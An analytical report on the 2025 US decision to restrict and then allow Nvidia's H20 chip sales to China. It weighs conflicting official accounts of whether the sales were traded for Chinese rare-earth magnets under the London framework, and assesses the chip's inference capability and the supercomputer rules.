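# Nvidia H20 sales and the 2025 US–China rare-earth deal

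## The H20 chip, rare-earth magnets and the London framework

The H20 is an artificial-intelligence chip that Nvidia designed in late 2023 for customers in China, with its computing power reduced to meet US export limits. In April 2025 the US government halted sales by requiring a license to export the chip to China. It changed course in July, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the change as part of a trade deal under which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets, which are used in motors, electronics and weapons. The Chinese government said the United States had approved the chip on its own initiative. Lawmakers, former officials and researchers who want tight limits on China's access to advanced chips objected both to the sales and to bargaining over a measure that the US government had justified on security grounds.

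Judging between these accounts requires knowing which restrictions each government had imposed by that summer, in what order, and which it had promised to lift.

### Export controls, licenses and letters

An export control is a government rule that forbids sending certain goods or technologies abroad, or allows it only with an export license, which is permission for a particular sale. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as advanced semiconductors. *Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the licensing procedure. BIS reviews each application with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, which make their own recommendations, and then approves it, denies it or returns it without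 action. BIS also checks foreign buyers and investigates violations.

Under a license requirement, companies can still legally export with approval from BIS. How close the requirement comes to a ban depends on how BIS treats applications, which can range from case-by-case review to a "presumption of denial".

Most export controls are published regulations, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can act more quickly by sending an "is informed" letter, in which it tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular product, destination or activity. A company that ships without the license breaks the export regulations, even though no published rule covers the sale, as the law firm Venable explains in *On Notice* (2024). One legal basis for such letters is BIS's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*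 (2025), which allows BIS to require a license where it sees "an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to" certain end uses, including a supercomputer in China. An official can give the notice orally if a written version follows within two working days.

### Why Nvidia built the H20

The H20 was Nvidia's second attempt to design around the US limits. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) traces the sequence. In October 2022 BIS restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100, which most leading AI developers then relied on. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower links between chips. A year later BIS changed its thresholds to cover those too, and in November 2023 Nvidia announced three more chips for the Chinese market, including the H20, a modified H100.

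AI chips do two jobs, training and inference. Training builds a model by having thousands of chips work through huge amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, which takes a vast amount of arithmetic. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers. It needs less arithmetic for each answer, but the chip must repeatedly fetch the model's numbers from memory, so fast memory matters a great deal. Nvidia sharply reduced the H20's raw computing power but gave it strong memory. In *Back to the Future*, the research firm Rhodium Group therefore judges the chip ill-suited to training large models and ideal for inference. Both supporters and opponents of the sale would later cite this combination.

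### What the magnets do

Rare earths are seventeen metals with unusual magnetic and optical properties. Some of them, when alloyed with iron or cobalt, make permanent magnets that are very strong for their size, and compact electric motors depend on them. The most common kind contains neodymium, iron and boron. Manufacturers add a little dysprosium or terbium so the magnet keeps its strength when the motor runs hot.

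A modern car contains dozens of these parts, whether or not it is electric. *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*, by two minerals specialists at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, lists automatic transmissions, alternators, power steering, seat belts, sensors and speakers as components that need the restricted minerals. The magnet may be a trivial share of the car's cost, but a carmaker cannot deliver a car without power steering, so the assembly line stops when the magnets run out. In May 2025 a shortage of rare earths led Ford to shut its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week, and Suzuki suspended production of its Swift.

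Buyers could not easily replace Chinese supplies. The United States had no capacity to separate heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium. The American producer MP Materials expected to be producing 1,000 tons of neodymium magnets a year by the end of 2025, compared with the 138,000 tons China had made in 2018.

### April 2025: two licensing rules in five days

On April 2, President Trump announced steep tariffs on imports from most of the world, including China. Two days later, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and customs administration jointly issued *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025), which took effect the same day. It required exporters to obtain a license for seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The controls cover products from raw metals and oxides to finished magnets, including samarium-cobalt magnets and any neodymium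 magnet containing terbium or dysprosium. MOFCOM cited national security and non-proliferation as its reasons. CSIS reads the measure as a response to the tariffs, and the timing strongly supports that reading.

Like the American rules, this was a licensing requirement, not an embargo. It applied to exports to every country, and MOFCOM could approve applications as quickly or slowly as it liked. CSIS estimated that by mid-June companies had submitted hundreds of applications and the ministry had approved about a quarter of them. Applicants also had to reveal a lot about their business. In a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025), Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that Beijing was demanding client lists and diagrams of product designs.

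On April 9, the同 day it raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 percent, the US government restricted H20 exports through an "is informed" letter from BIS. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, reports that the company needed a license to export the H20 to China, Hong Kong, Macau and other countries under US arms restrictions, or to companies based in any of them. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. On April 14 the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely.

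The government's stated reason was the risk that buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer in China or divert them to one. This wording follows the supercomputer regulation almost phrase for phrase. Nvidia's filing does not mention tariffs, rare earths or negotiations. On paper, then, the April restriction was an ordinary security measure, though an unusually informal one. Rhodium Group pointed out in the second half of July that BIS had still not followed the letter with a published rule.

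The requirement worked as a ban in practice. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter before the requirement took effect. According to Nvidia (2025), the company then took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it no longer had buyers for, and did not ship another $2.5 billion of orders.

### The Geneva truce and the quarrel over licenses

By early May the tariffs were high enough to stop much of the trade between the two countries. Negotiators met in Geneva, and the two governments published their agreement on May 12. In the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025), each side cancels the previous month's increases, suspends 24 percentage points of its remaining new tariff for 90 days and keeps the other 10. China also promises to lift or pause any "non-tariff countermeasures taken against the United States" since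 April 2.

Nearly all of the later dispute came from that clause, which does not name rare earths. The Trump administration read it as covering China's April 4 licensing rule, which fell within the clause's dates. According to CSIS's *London Calling*, Beijing replied that the rule concerned the minerals' possible military use and was compatible with the agreement. The text gave the Chinese reading some support, since a rule that applies to every country is not obviously a measure "against the United States". But American factories were running short of the minerals, and a promise to remove countermeasures was worth little to Washington if it left the most painful one in place. The Geneva statement contains no American commitment on export controls, including those on the H20.

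Beijing had its own grievance. On May 13, one day after the truce, BIS issued guidance that using the Ascend AI chips made by Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, would violate US export controls. China's rare-earth licensing rule was already more than five weeks old by then, so the guidance at most gave Beijing a reason to go on approving licenses slowly. Rhodium Group treats the guidance as the event that led China to restrict licenses and places it after the London talks, but the Congressional Research Service dates it to May.

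### The countermeasures of late May

Trump accused China of breaking the Geneva agreement. His administration looked for things China needed and chose ethane, chip-design software and jet engines.

Ethane is a component of natural gas that chemical plants use to make plastics. About half of all US ethane exports go to China, Fortune (2025) reported, and exporters cannot easily redirect the cargoes. On May 23 BIS wrote to the largest exporter, Enterprise Products, that it needed a license to ship ethane and butane to China because of an unacceptable risk of military use. On May 29 the software company Synopsys (2025) announced that it had also received a BIS letter with new restrictions on China. Synopsys makes electronic design automation (EDA) software, which engineers use to lay out chips before production. BIS sent letters to three EDA firms. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) called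 the letters a novel use of the instrument, since BIS had traditionally named particular suspect buyers but now named China itself as the diversion risk. The firm noted that BIS had already used the same instrument to restrict the H20 in April.

The government also suspended some sales of jet-engine components. The orders reached well beyond these three industries. Baird Maritime's *US terminal operator warns its ethane, butane exports to China could fall*, citing Reuters, reports that the government told a broad range of companies to stop shipping without a license and revoked some suppliers' existing licenses. Separately, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced on May 28 that the United States would "aggressively" revoke the visas of Chinese students.

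BIS justified the ethane letter with a formal finding of military risk, but within five weeks Lutnick publicly listed the ethane curbs among the "countermeasures" that would be lifted once China delivered rare earths. A security rationale in a BIS letter is therefore weak evidence that the government considered the measure non-negotiable. It doesn't prove that the measure was negotiable either, and the H20 letter went out in April, before the dispute over licenses began.

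### What each side promised in London

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, spoke by telephone on June 5 and agreed to send negotiators to London. The negotiators met there on June 9 and 10 and reached what is known as the London framework. This time the two governments issued no joint statement, so the terms have to be pieced together from what officials said.

Trump gave the first account of the framework on June 11, when he announced that China would supply magnets and rare earths "up front", that Chinese students could stay, and that US tariffs on Chinese goods would be 55 percent, including duties from before 2025. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent appeared before the House Ways and Means Committee and would not commit to giving it the full details, as Budryk (2025) reported in *US Treasury Secretary won't commit to sharing China trade agreement details*.

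Two weeks later, on June 26, Lutnick confirmed that the two sides had signed two days earlier. He told Bloomberg that China was "going to deliver rare earths to us" and that once it had, "we'll take down our countermeasures". Dlouhy, Leinz and Mathieu (2025), in *Lutnick says U.S.-China trade truce signed, 10 deals imminent*, identify the countermeasures as those imposed before the London talks, including measures on ethane, chip software and jet engines. The H20 is not on their list, and Bessent had told the Senate just after the talks that there would be no "quid pro quo on chips for rare earths".

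MOFCOM issued its own version on June 27. *Bessent says new U.S.-China deal is a sign of 'de-escalation'* (Kurtenbach and Weissert, 2025) quotes the ministry as saying that China would "review and approve eligible export applications for controlled items" in accordance with its law, and that the United States would lift "a series of restrictive measures". The ministry did not name rare earths or any specific American measure.

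The two versions are compatible but describe different commitments. Lutnick and Bessent spoke of magnets flowing. MOFCOM undertook to process applications, without specifying a quantity or deadline, and kept the licensing system that let it slow the flow again. The phrase "a series of restrictive measures" is also vague enough to cover almost anything, including the H20 letter.

Neither government appears to have published the text of the London framework, which would settle the matter. CSIS noted after the signing that the full text had not been released. The two governments issued their next joint statement in August, after a further round of talks in Stockholm. The White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm* (2025) recalls their commitments under the Geneva statement and mentions London only when giving the place and dates of a meeting.

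### From the end of the countermeasures to the H20 announcement

Washington cautiously began to lift its restrictions before it had received the magnets. BIS wrote again to Enterprise Products (2025) on June 25, and that week the Commerce Department told energy companies that they could load ethane onto tankers and sail it to China, but not unload it there without authorization. On July 2 BIS withdrew its restrictions on Synopsys (2025), effective immediately. The Congressional Research Service links that step directly to China's agreement to resume licensing magnets for American firms. The ethane requirement was also temporary.

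The April letter on the H20 stayed in force. On July 10 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump at the White House, then left for Beijing on his third trip to China that year. On July 14 the company published a short post about the two visits. It told customers that it was filing applications to sell the H20 in China again, that the US government had assured it "that licenses will be granted", and that it hoped to start deliveries soon. Nvidia had not yet received the licenses, although headlines the next morning treated the assurance as an approval. In the post, Nvidia did not explain why the government had changed its mind or mention rare earths or the London talks.

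## What Lutnick said, and whether the chips were in the deal

Lutnick linked the H20 to rare earths on July 15, 2025, the day after Nvidia's post. "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," he told Reuters, in a report carried by Malay Mail. On CNBC, he said that in "the magnets deal with the Chinese" the administration had told them "that we would start to resell them", according to NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks* (2025). House Democrats later quoted the opening of that sentence, "We held it up, and then", in a letter from Rep. Linda Sánchez's office (2025). Lutnick did not say who had made the promise, when, or whether anyone had written it down.

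Two colleagues supported him the same day. Bloomberg TV asked Bessent why the administration had changed its mind, and he called the H20 restriction "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London". Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* also quotes his answer when the interviewer asked whether this was a quid pro quo: "I think it was all part of a mosaic. They had things we wanted." David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, cited Bessent and said the approval was "all part of the overall trade negotiation".

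Only Lutnick described a promise to China. A negotiator can "use" a restriction by offering to lift it or by threatening to keep it, and a "mosaic" could be almost any set of concessions.

### What officials had said in June

Five weeks earlier, the same administration had said that the H20 was not on offer. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, told CNBC on June 9, as the London talks opened, that the United States would ease export controls once China agreed to release rare earths. Export Compliance Daily's *US Offers to Lift Some Chip Controls* reports him saying that the easing would apply to other semiconductors, while the "very, very high end Nvidia stuff", including the H20, would stay restricted.

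Bessent went further on June 11, the day after the talks ended. "There is no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths," he told a Senate appropriations subcommittee. Senator Chris Van Hollen asked whether the administration planned to give China more access to advanced chips. Bessent replied that it had "done just the opposite" and cited the restriction on the H20, which he called "a very upper-end chip", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Not Easing Chip Export Controls to Get China's Critical Minerals*. In July, however, he said he had used that restriction as a bargaining tool in the two rounds of talks before this testimony.

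On June 12 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Gregory Meeks, its senior Democrat, asked whether he had approved any export controls to give the administration leverage in trade talks. Kessler said no, and that BIS based controls on an assessment of national security and foreign policy interests. In a July 27 letter from the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, Meeks and Krishnamoorthi told Lutnick that his and Bessent's remarks contradicted this sworn testimony. The remarks and the testimony don't fully contradict each other, because Kessler was explaining why BIS imposes controls, and cabinet members could have started bargaining with one that BIS had imposed for security reasons. Bessent's own statements are much harder to reconcile with each other.

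### Beijing's reply

China first responded on July 15, when reporters asked a foreign ministry spokesperson about Nvidia's plans. The spokesperson repeated China's general objection to politicizing technology and trade, which did not support Lutnick's account.

MOFCOM gave a more precise answer in a statement on July 18. *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says* (Wang, 2025) translates it in full. The ministry said that the two sides had finalized the London framework, that China was approving qualifying export applications, and that "in early July" the United States had lifted the restrictions discussed in the talks. In a new paragraph, it then said that Washington "has now taken the initiative to announce" that it would authorize H20 sales. The English version in China Daily (2025) is nearly identical.

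The dates in this account fit the withdrawal of the chip-software restrictions on July 2. *China, US step up efforts to implement London framework outcomes* (Song, 2025) reports that on July 4 MOFCOM described the American notices letting companies resume exports as part of carrying out the framework. So the ministry had connected those notices to London before the H20 became an issue.

The newsletter Geopolitechs concluded from the reply that the London deal had covered chip-design software, ethane and aircraft engines but not the H20. Trivium China headlined its report *China denies asking for Nvidia H20 chip approval* (2025), but wrote more cautiously in the text that MOFCOM was "implying" a unilateral American decision. "Implying" is more accurate than "denies" because MOFCOM never said that the negotiators had left the chip out, and on a strict reading it credited Washington only with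 the initiative in making the announcement. That leaves room for a private understanding, but MOFCOM could have listed the H20 with the other restrictions if it had wanted to confirm Lutnick's account.

Permission to sell the H20 may have been an unannounced term of the London deal, or the United States may have granted it afterwards as a gesture of goodwill. It is also possible that Nvidia won approval by lobbying and that officials then explained the decision as trade policy.

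### An unannounced term of the London deal

Lutnick and Bessent were two of the three lead American negotiators in London, so they knew what the United States had promised. The framework is unpublished and MOFCOM's wording in June was vague, so the deal could have included a term on H20 sales. A secret term would also explain Bessent's denial, since he could hardly have told senators that he had just traded away the control he was citing as proof of toughness.

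If the chips were part of the deal, Bessent misled a Senate panel. The rest of the record is also hard to reconcile with their inclusion. The H20 was missing from the June 26 list of countermeasures, and it is hard to see why Lutnick would hide the term that day and volunteer it less than three weeks later. Washington also did not lift the H20 letter when it lifted the other restrictions in early July.

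Bessent's July 15 interview is also hard to reconcile with a June promise to allow the sales. He said the licenses would depend on a judgment that Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers "already have an equivalent chip". If the United States had already promised the sales, it had no need to make that judgment in July, except perhaps as a public justification.

The two sides could have added the H20 after they left London, since they kept negotiating for two weeks before signing on June 24. This narrower version fits the June statements better, because Hassett and Bessent would have been telling the truth when they spoke. But the chip's absence from the June 26 list and MOFCOM's reply both count against it.

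Some later analysts nonetheless treat the chip as a term of the deal. CSIS's 2026 paper *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* says that China agreed in June to license rare earths in exchange for several American steps, including "allowing licensed exports of Nvidia H20 GPUs". It doesn't explain the basis for this or discuss MOFCOM's reply and the June denials. Caixin Global (2025), a Chinese business publication, also repeated Lutnick's version eight days after MOFCOM had answered it. These accounts show how widely people accepted Lutnick's claim, but they add little independent evidence for it.

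### A goodwill step after the deal

Washington may instead have carried out the London terms and then allowed H20 sales as an extra concession, to keep magnet shipments going and prepare for the next round of talks. The timing fits this explanation. On July 15 Bessent said that the two governments, "having settled on tariffs, on the export controls", could move to the next stage, and that he expected to meet his Chinese counterpart within weeks. "Mosaic" also fits concessions that nobody had formally linked. Lutnick's "we told them that we would start to resell them" could refer to an informal assurance, but he also told Reuters that "we put that in the trade deal", which cannot be read that way.

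China seems to have wanted the chips. Later that summer, Huang told reporters in Taiwan that the Chinese authorities had asked him to work with the Trump administration to secure the H20 licenses, according to the technology site Wccftech. That request means MOFCOM's description of an American initiative was incomplete, but it does not make the chip a term of the agreement between the two governments.

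There is no sign that Washington presented the approval to China as a gesture. Nvidia announced it, not the government, and no American official called it goodwill. MOFCOM noted the approval, then immediately complained about the May guidance on Huawei's chips.

### A decision that Nvidia won

In their letter, Krishnamoorthi and Meeks cited a New York Times report that Trump had made up his mind by the end of his hour-long meeting with Huang on July 10, four days before Nvidia's announcement. They inferred that he had not consulted the departments that normally review export licenses. If the Times was right, the London framework probably had not committed the United States to the sales, because such a commitment would have left Trump with nothing to decide.

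In the months between the April restriction and the meeting, Huang traveled with Trump, testified before Congress and courted allies in the White House, according to the opening of the Times article, which is reproduced in OODA Loop's *How Nvidia's Jensen Huang Persuaded Trump to Sell A.I. Chips to China*. Quartz's *Jensen Huang walked into the White House* reports that Huang put his case to Lutnick as well as Trump. So Lutnick had probably heard Nvidia's arguments only days before he attributed the decision to the magnets deal.

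Trump later described the approval as a favor to Nvidia. In August he said he had asked the company for a share of its H20 revenue "because I'm giving you a release", as quoted in the Sánchez letter. In this account, Nvidia received the concession and paid for it in cash, and China and its magnets played no part.

The evidence for lobbying is still circumstantial. The Next Platform's *The Art Of The GPU Deal* (2025) pointed out that neither Nvidia nor the White House had disclosed what the two men discussed. Speaking in Beijing on July 16, Huang played down his influence, saying "We can only influence them, inform them" and that the rest was "out of our control", according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday.

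Access to Trump had also failed to protect the chip once before. On April 9, Feng and Allyn (2025) reported in *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* that the administration had dropped its plan to restrict the H20 after Huang attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Trump's Florida club. BIS sent its letter to Nvidia the same day.

The truce over rare earths is an obvious candidate for what had changed by July. It gave the administration a reason to avoid new quarrels with Beijing and made an approval easier to defend, so it may help explain why Trump agreed. Huang's visit best explains the timing of the decision. Together, these explanations fit the known dates and statements better than a secret term in the deal does, but if they are right, Lutnick's "we put that in the trade deal" was an exaggeration at best.

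### Why each government described it as it did

In June the administration had good reason to deny any bargain. American law authorizes export controls for national security and foreign policy purposes, and senators were asking whether these controls could be bargained away. By mid-July the reversal on the H20 was public and the criticism had changed, with Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, accusing the administration of "appeasing Nvidia's CEO". If the H20 had helped secure rare-earth magnets, the administration could answer that the United States had received something in return.

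In making this defense, Lutnick and Bessent admitted that they had bargained with a security measure. An admission against one's own interest is usually good evidence, but the alternative here was to admit that the president had dropped the measure after a chief executive's visit, which was arguably more embarrassing.

Beijing had little to gain by agreeing with Lutnick. Acknowledging a trade of magnets for chips would have made its rare-earth licensing, officially a routine matter of Chinese law, look like a means of pressure. It would also have implied that China had already received a major concession and owed something for it. MOFCOM treated the approval as Washington's own choice, which let it accept the chips and keep asking for more. In the same statement, it urged the United States to "continue to roll back" its restrictions. Neither government has explained its wording, so these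 motives are inferred from what each stood to gain.

### Huang's testimony and the missing documents

Two House committees interviewed Huang under oath on December 1, 2026, chiefly about whether Nvidia chips had reached China through a customer called Megaspeed. They released the 253-page transcript three days later. The excerpts in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) concern his security clearance, Chinese espionage, smuggling and human rights. Neither these excerpts nor the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) covers why Trump reversed the H20 restriction.

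Huang said that Trump later bargained with him personally over the government's share of H200 sales (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). The H200 is a stronger chip that the administration opened to China in late 2025. Trump asked for 50 percent, Huang suggested 15, and they settled on 25. This makes it easier to believe that the two men also settled the H20 decision between themselves, but it is not evidence that they did.

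In closed-door testimony, Huang denied that senior Chinese officials had asked him to oppose tighter export restrictions or to lobby Trump for the H200 or the newer Blackwell chips (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony*). But in 2025 he had said that the Chinese authorities asked him to secure licenses for the H20. Both statements can be true if the denial covered only new restrictions and the later chips.

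Nvidia's records may not help much. Huang named Trump and Lutnick as his two main contacts in the administration and said he generally took Trump's calls alone. He told the committees he routinely deletes messages and could not recall whether he had deleted any to or from either man.

The most direct evidence would be the text the two governments signed on June 24, 2025, with any annexes. If the H20 is not in it, the negotiators' notes could still show whether an American official had promised the sales orally. BIS's files should show when the bureau received the order to start approving licenses, and whether the other reviewing departments had given their views. An order from before July 10 would seriously weaken the claim that Huang won the decision at the White House that day.

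Congress has obtained such files before. In November 2026 the Foreign Affairs Committee released license records for the H200. Meeks has since called for documents and testimony from Nvidia and senior officials. Lutnick is due to testify publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17. Senators can then ask him who made the promise to China and when it was made.

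## Whether the H20 was safe to sell

Trump's officials argued that selling the H20 was safe and served American interests. In his July 15 interview with CNBC, Lutnick ranked the H20 "fourth best" among American chips. Rabello (2025), in *Lutnick*, also quotes him arguing that China should get "enough that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software built around them. Lowe (2025), in *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*, reports that David Sacks called the H20 a "deprecated chip", an engineering term for a product being phased out. Sacks also wanted American companies to take market share from Huawei.

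### The case for selling

The argument starts from Bessent's claim that Huawei already had an equivalent chip. If that was true, a ban denied China very little and gave Huawei many customers who had no other supplier. Huawei could use their money to develop its next chip and later compete with Nvidia abroad. Bessent's claim had some basis, since Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, does several times as much arithmetic per second as the H20.

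Software makes the argument stronger. Programmers write software for Nvidia's chips with a set of tools called CUDA, and moving that software to another company's chips takes time and introduces bugs. Huawei's rival tools, CANN, were much less mature in 2025, and Rhodium Group expected Nvidia to have no trouble finding buyers for the H20 in the near term. A ban gives Chinese engineers a reason to help Huawei fix CANN, which they have little reason to do as long as they can buy Nvidia chips.

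Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argues for the sales on separate grounds in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*. He calls the H20 a chip "for deployment, not development", because a country that can import only H20s lacks the hardware to build a competitive frontier model. American policy had until then aimed to stop China from building such models, so a ban on inference chips such as the H20 would suggest that Washington now wanted to hold back Chinese growth in general.

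The administration's reasoning leads to what Rhodium Group calls a sliding scale, in which the limit on chip performance rises as Chinese chips improve, so that American companies always have something slightly better to offer. Lutnick described the goal as staying one step ahead of what the Chinese can build. The Biden administration had instead fixed the limit and meant to keep China below it while American chips improved, a policy Rhodium calls "freeze-in-place". Under a sliding scale, controls on chipmaking machinery would logically stay in place, since they slow Huawei's progress. However, Rhodium saw a problem with the incentives, because Beijing's spending on Huawei would bring it both better Chinese chips and access to better American ones.

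### What the chip could do

"Fourth best" is a fair description of the H20's computing power, but not of its memory. The table compares the H20 with the standard server version of the H100. A teraflop is a trillion arithmetic operations per second.

| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power, 16-bit arithmetic | 148 teraflops | 989 teraflops |
| Memory | 96 gigabytes | 80 gigabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 terabytes per second | 3.35 terabytes per second |

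The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives a matching figure for the H200, which uses the H100's processor with more memory and has over six times the H20's processing power. But the H20 has more memory than the H100 and reads data from it faster. Nvidia could leave the memory strong because the US thresholds covered processing power and processing power per unit of chip area, but didn't cover memory bandwidth.

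The extra bandwidth helps in inference, where the chip rereads the model's numbers for every word fragment it generates. If those numbers fill 70 gigabytes, an H100 can read them about 48 times a second and an H20 about 57 times, so the H20 can generate up to 57 fragments a second for a single user, a fifth more than the H100. *The H20 Problem*, an April 2025 paper from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also gives a 20 percent advantage, citing a 2023 estimate by the chip analysts SemiAnalysis.

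The H20's advantage doesn't extend to all inference. When a chip serves many users at once, it can use each read of the model's weights from memory for all of them, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Arithmetic is also the bottleneck when the chip processes a long document before answering. The H100 is faster in both cases, so "20 percent faster at inference" is true of only part of the work, though an important part.

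Inference was a growing part of AI work. AI Frontiers' *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America's AI Edge* links this growth to reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models write far more text per question, so a country with more inference chips can get better answers as well as serve more people. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* adds that China's computing capacity is scattered over many sites, which had been a handicap for training because it needs closely linked chips, but matters less for inference.

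Inference had also become part of building models, which weakens Leicht's distinction between deployment and development. Developers have a model generate many trial answers, then train it or its successor on the good ones. As the Institute for Progress points out, inference chips can generate these answers. A company that already has some training chips can therefore use H20s for this step and keep the training chips free for training.

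### Tencent and the supercomputer rule

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, had supported the April restriction. On July 18, 2025, he wrote to Lutnick that Chinese companies were already using H20s in supercomputers, which would break the rule BIS had cited in its letter to Nvidia. His example was the internet company Tencent, which had reportedly trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s. Moolenaar wrote that the training "almost certainly" took at least one cluster of more than 200 petaflops, or roughly 4,550 chips.

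US regulations define a supercomputer as a system that reaches 200 petaflops (200,000 teraflops) in 32-bit arithmetic, or 100 petaflops at double precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. Each H20 runs at about 44 teraflops in 32-bit arithmetic, so the 4,550 chips in Moolenaar's cluster would reach 200 petaflops. The Institute for Progress estimated that about 2,700 H20s, with their racks and aisles, would fill some 15,300 cubic feet. At the same density, 4,550 would need about 26,000 cubic feet, so the cluster meets both parts of the definition.

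The Institute for Progress, which Moolenaar cites for the example, sets the limit lower, at about 2,700 chips, because it uses the H20's 74 teraflops in TF32, a faster Nvidia format that stores numbers in 32 bits but multiplies them less precisely. Tencent never disclosed how long the training took, but the institute calculated that a cluster just under 2,700 chips would have needed four to nine months. Since DeepSeek had trained a model of similar size in less than two months, the institute concluded that Tencent had most likely used a bigger, illegal cluster. But 4,550 chips could have done the work in roughly two and a half to five months, a believable schedule for a company that wanted to stay within the law. Tencent's published instructions also mention H20s only for fine-tuning, a shorter stage that follows the main training. On Moolenaar's own count, a violation is therefore plausible,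 but "almost certainly" is too strong.

The size of the orders also made the institute suspicious. By early April, Tencent, Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s, or about 1.3 million chips at some $12,000 each. To keep every cluster below 2,700 chips, they would have had to split them among nearly 500 sites, and companies rarely build many small clusters when they can build a few large ones.

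### The letters of July 28

Lutnick received two more letters ten days after Moolenaar's. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an AI policy group, published one from 20 former officials and policy experts, including Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. They called the H20 "a potent accelerator of China's frontier AI capabilities" and expected the next generation of Chinese models to depend on it.

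The signatories' claim that the H20 outperforms the H100 at inference comes from *The H20 Problem*, which one of them, Tim Fist, co-wrote. Moolenaar also used that paper in his letter, so the two letters' agreement on the chip's technical merits is weaker evidence than it looks.

The experts also argued that every H20 for China meant fewer chips for American companies, because Nvidia makes the H20 with many of the same components and packaging plants as its newest Blackwell chips, which were sold out for months. This is a good argument against making more H20s, but a weak one against selling those that Nvidia had already built and written off in the spring.

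On military use, the letter cites China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which the armed forces draw on civilian technology, and a US official's statement that DeepSeek had helped Chinese military and intelligence operations. The signers "fully expect" the Chinese military to use H20s and the models that run on them. They name no military program that had done so, but their expectation is reasonable because an exporter can't easily tell whether a data center is used for civilian or military work.

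Five senior Senate Democrats, including Mark Warner of the Intelligence Committee and the minority leader, Chuck Schumer, wrote the same day. *Top Senate Democrats Sound Alarm on Administration's Decision* (2025), from Warner's office, quotes their view that the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 "give the PRC capabilities that its domestically-developed chipsets cannot". They cited "the importance that the PRC places on access to them" as evidence. Apart from the question of whether the chips were dangerous, they also objected that the administration had treated them as a trade concession.

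### America's best chips or China's

Moolenaar called ranking the H20 against other American chips "the wrong comparison". The controls exist to limit what China can do, so he wanted to compare the H20 with the chips that Chinese companies could make "at a relevant scale". By that standard, a fourth-best American chip could still be the best one available to a Chinese buyer.

Much then depends on how many chips Huawei could produce. Kessler, the BIS chief, had told Congress in June that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025. Rhodium Group reports other projections of 700,000 or more. The higher figures include chips that Huawei assembled from parts made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, and obtained through front companies despite US controls. The Institute for Progress thought Huawei might have enough of these parts for about a million 910Cs, which would last for a while,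 but it couldn't easily replace them.

Bessent's claim of an "equivalent chip" was defensible for a single chip but wrong for the Chinese market as a whole, because Huawei's chips were far too scarce to replace the H20. The $16 billion order alone amounted to nearly twice the higher estimate of 700,000 chips, and more than six times Kessler's figure. The 910C was also slower than the H20 at much of inference, though stronger in raw arithmetic. The institute put it at about 60 percent of the H100's performance in inference, which would make it half as fast as an H20 on the work where the H20 does best.

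In a second letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), dated August 25, though, Moolenaar proposed that the limit move with China's own chipmaking, under a "rolling technical threshold". American companies could sell chips that were at most "a marginal improvement" on the best that China makes in commercial quantities, and BIS would reset the level each year from an intelligence assessment. He also proposed capping China's total computing power, domestic and imported, at 10 percent of America's.

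Moolenaar's plan is also a sliding scale, and Lutnick's phrase "one step ahead" nearly describes it. Moolenaar shared the administration's aim of keeping China dependent on American hardware, but he tied the limit to what China can mass-produce and counted the total as well as the quality of each chip. His plan shares the weakness Rhodium found in the administration's, because Chinese progress would still raise the limit.

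The cap would be hard to run. BIS would need a reliable figure for Chinese production, and the estimates for 2025 differed by a factor of at least three and a half. The letter also doesn't explain how to add up chips with such different strengths. If BIS counted only 16-bit arithmetic, 1.3 million H20s would count as no more than about 200,000 H100s, and the cap would barely account for the inference capacity that worried Moolenaar.

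### What Chinese companies bought

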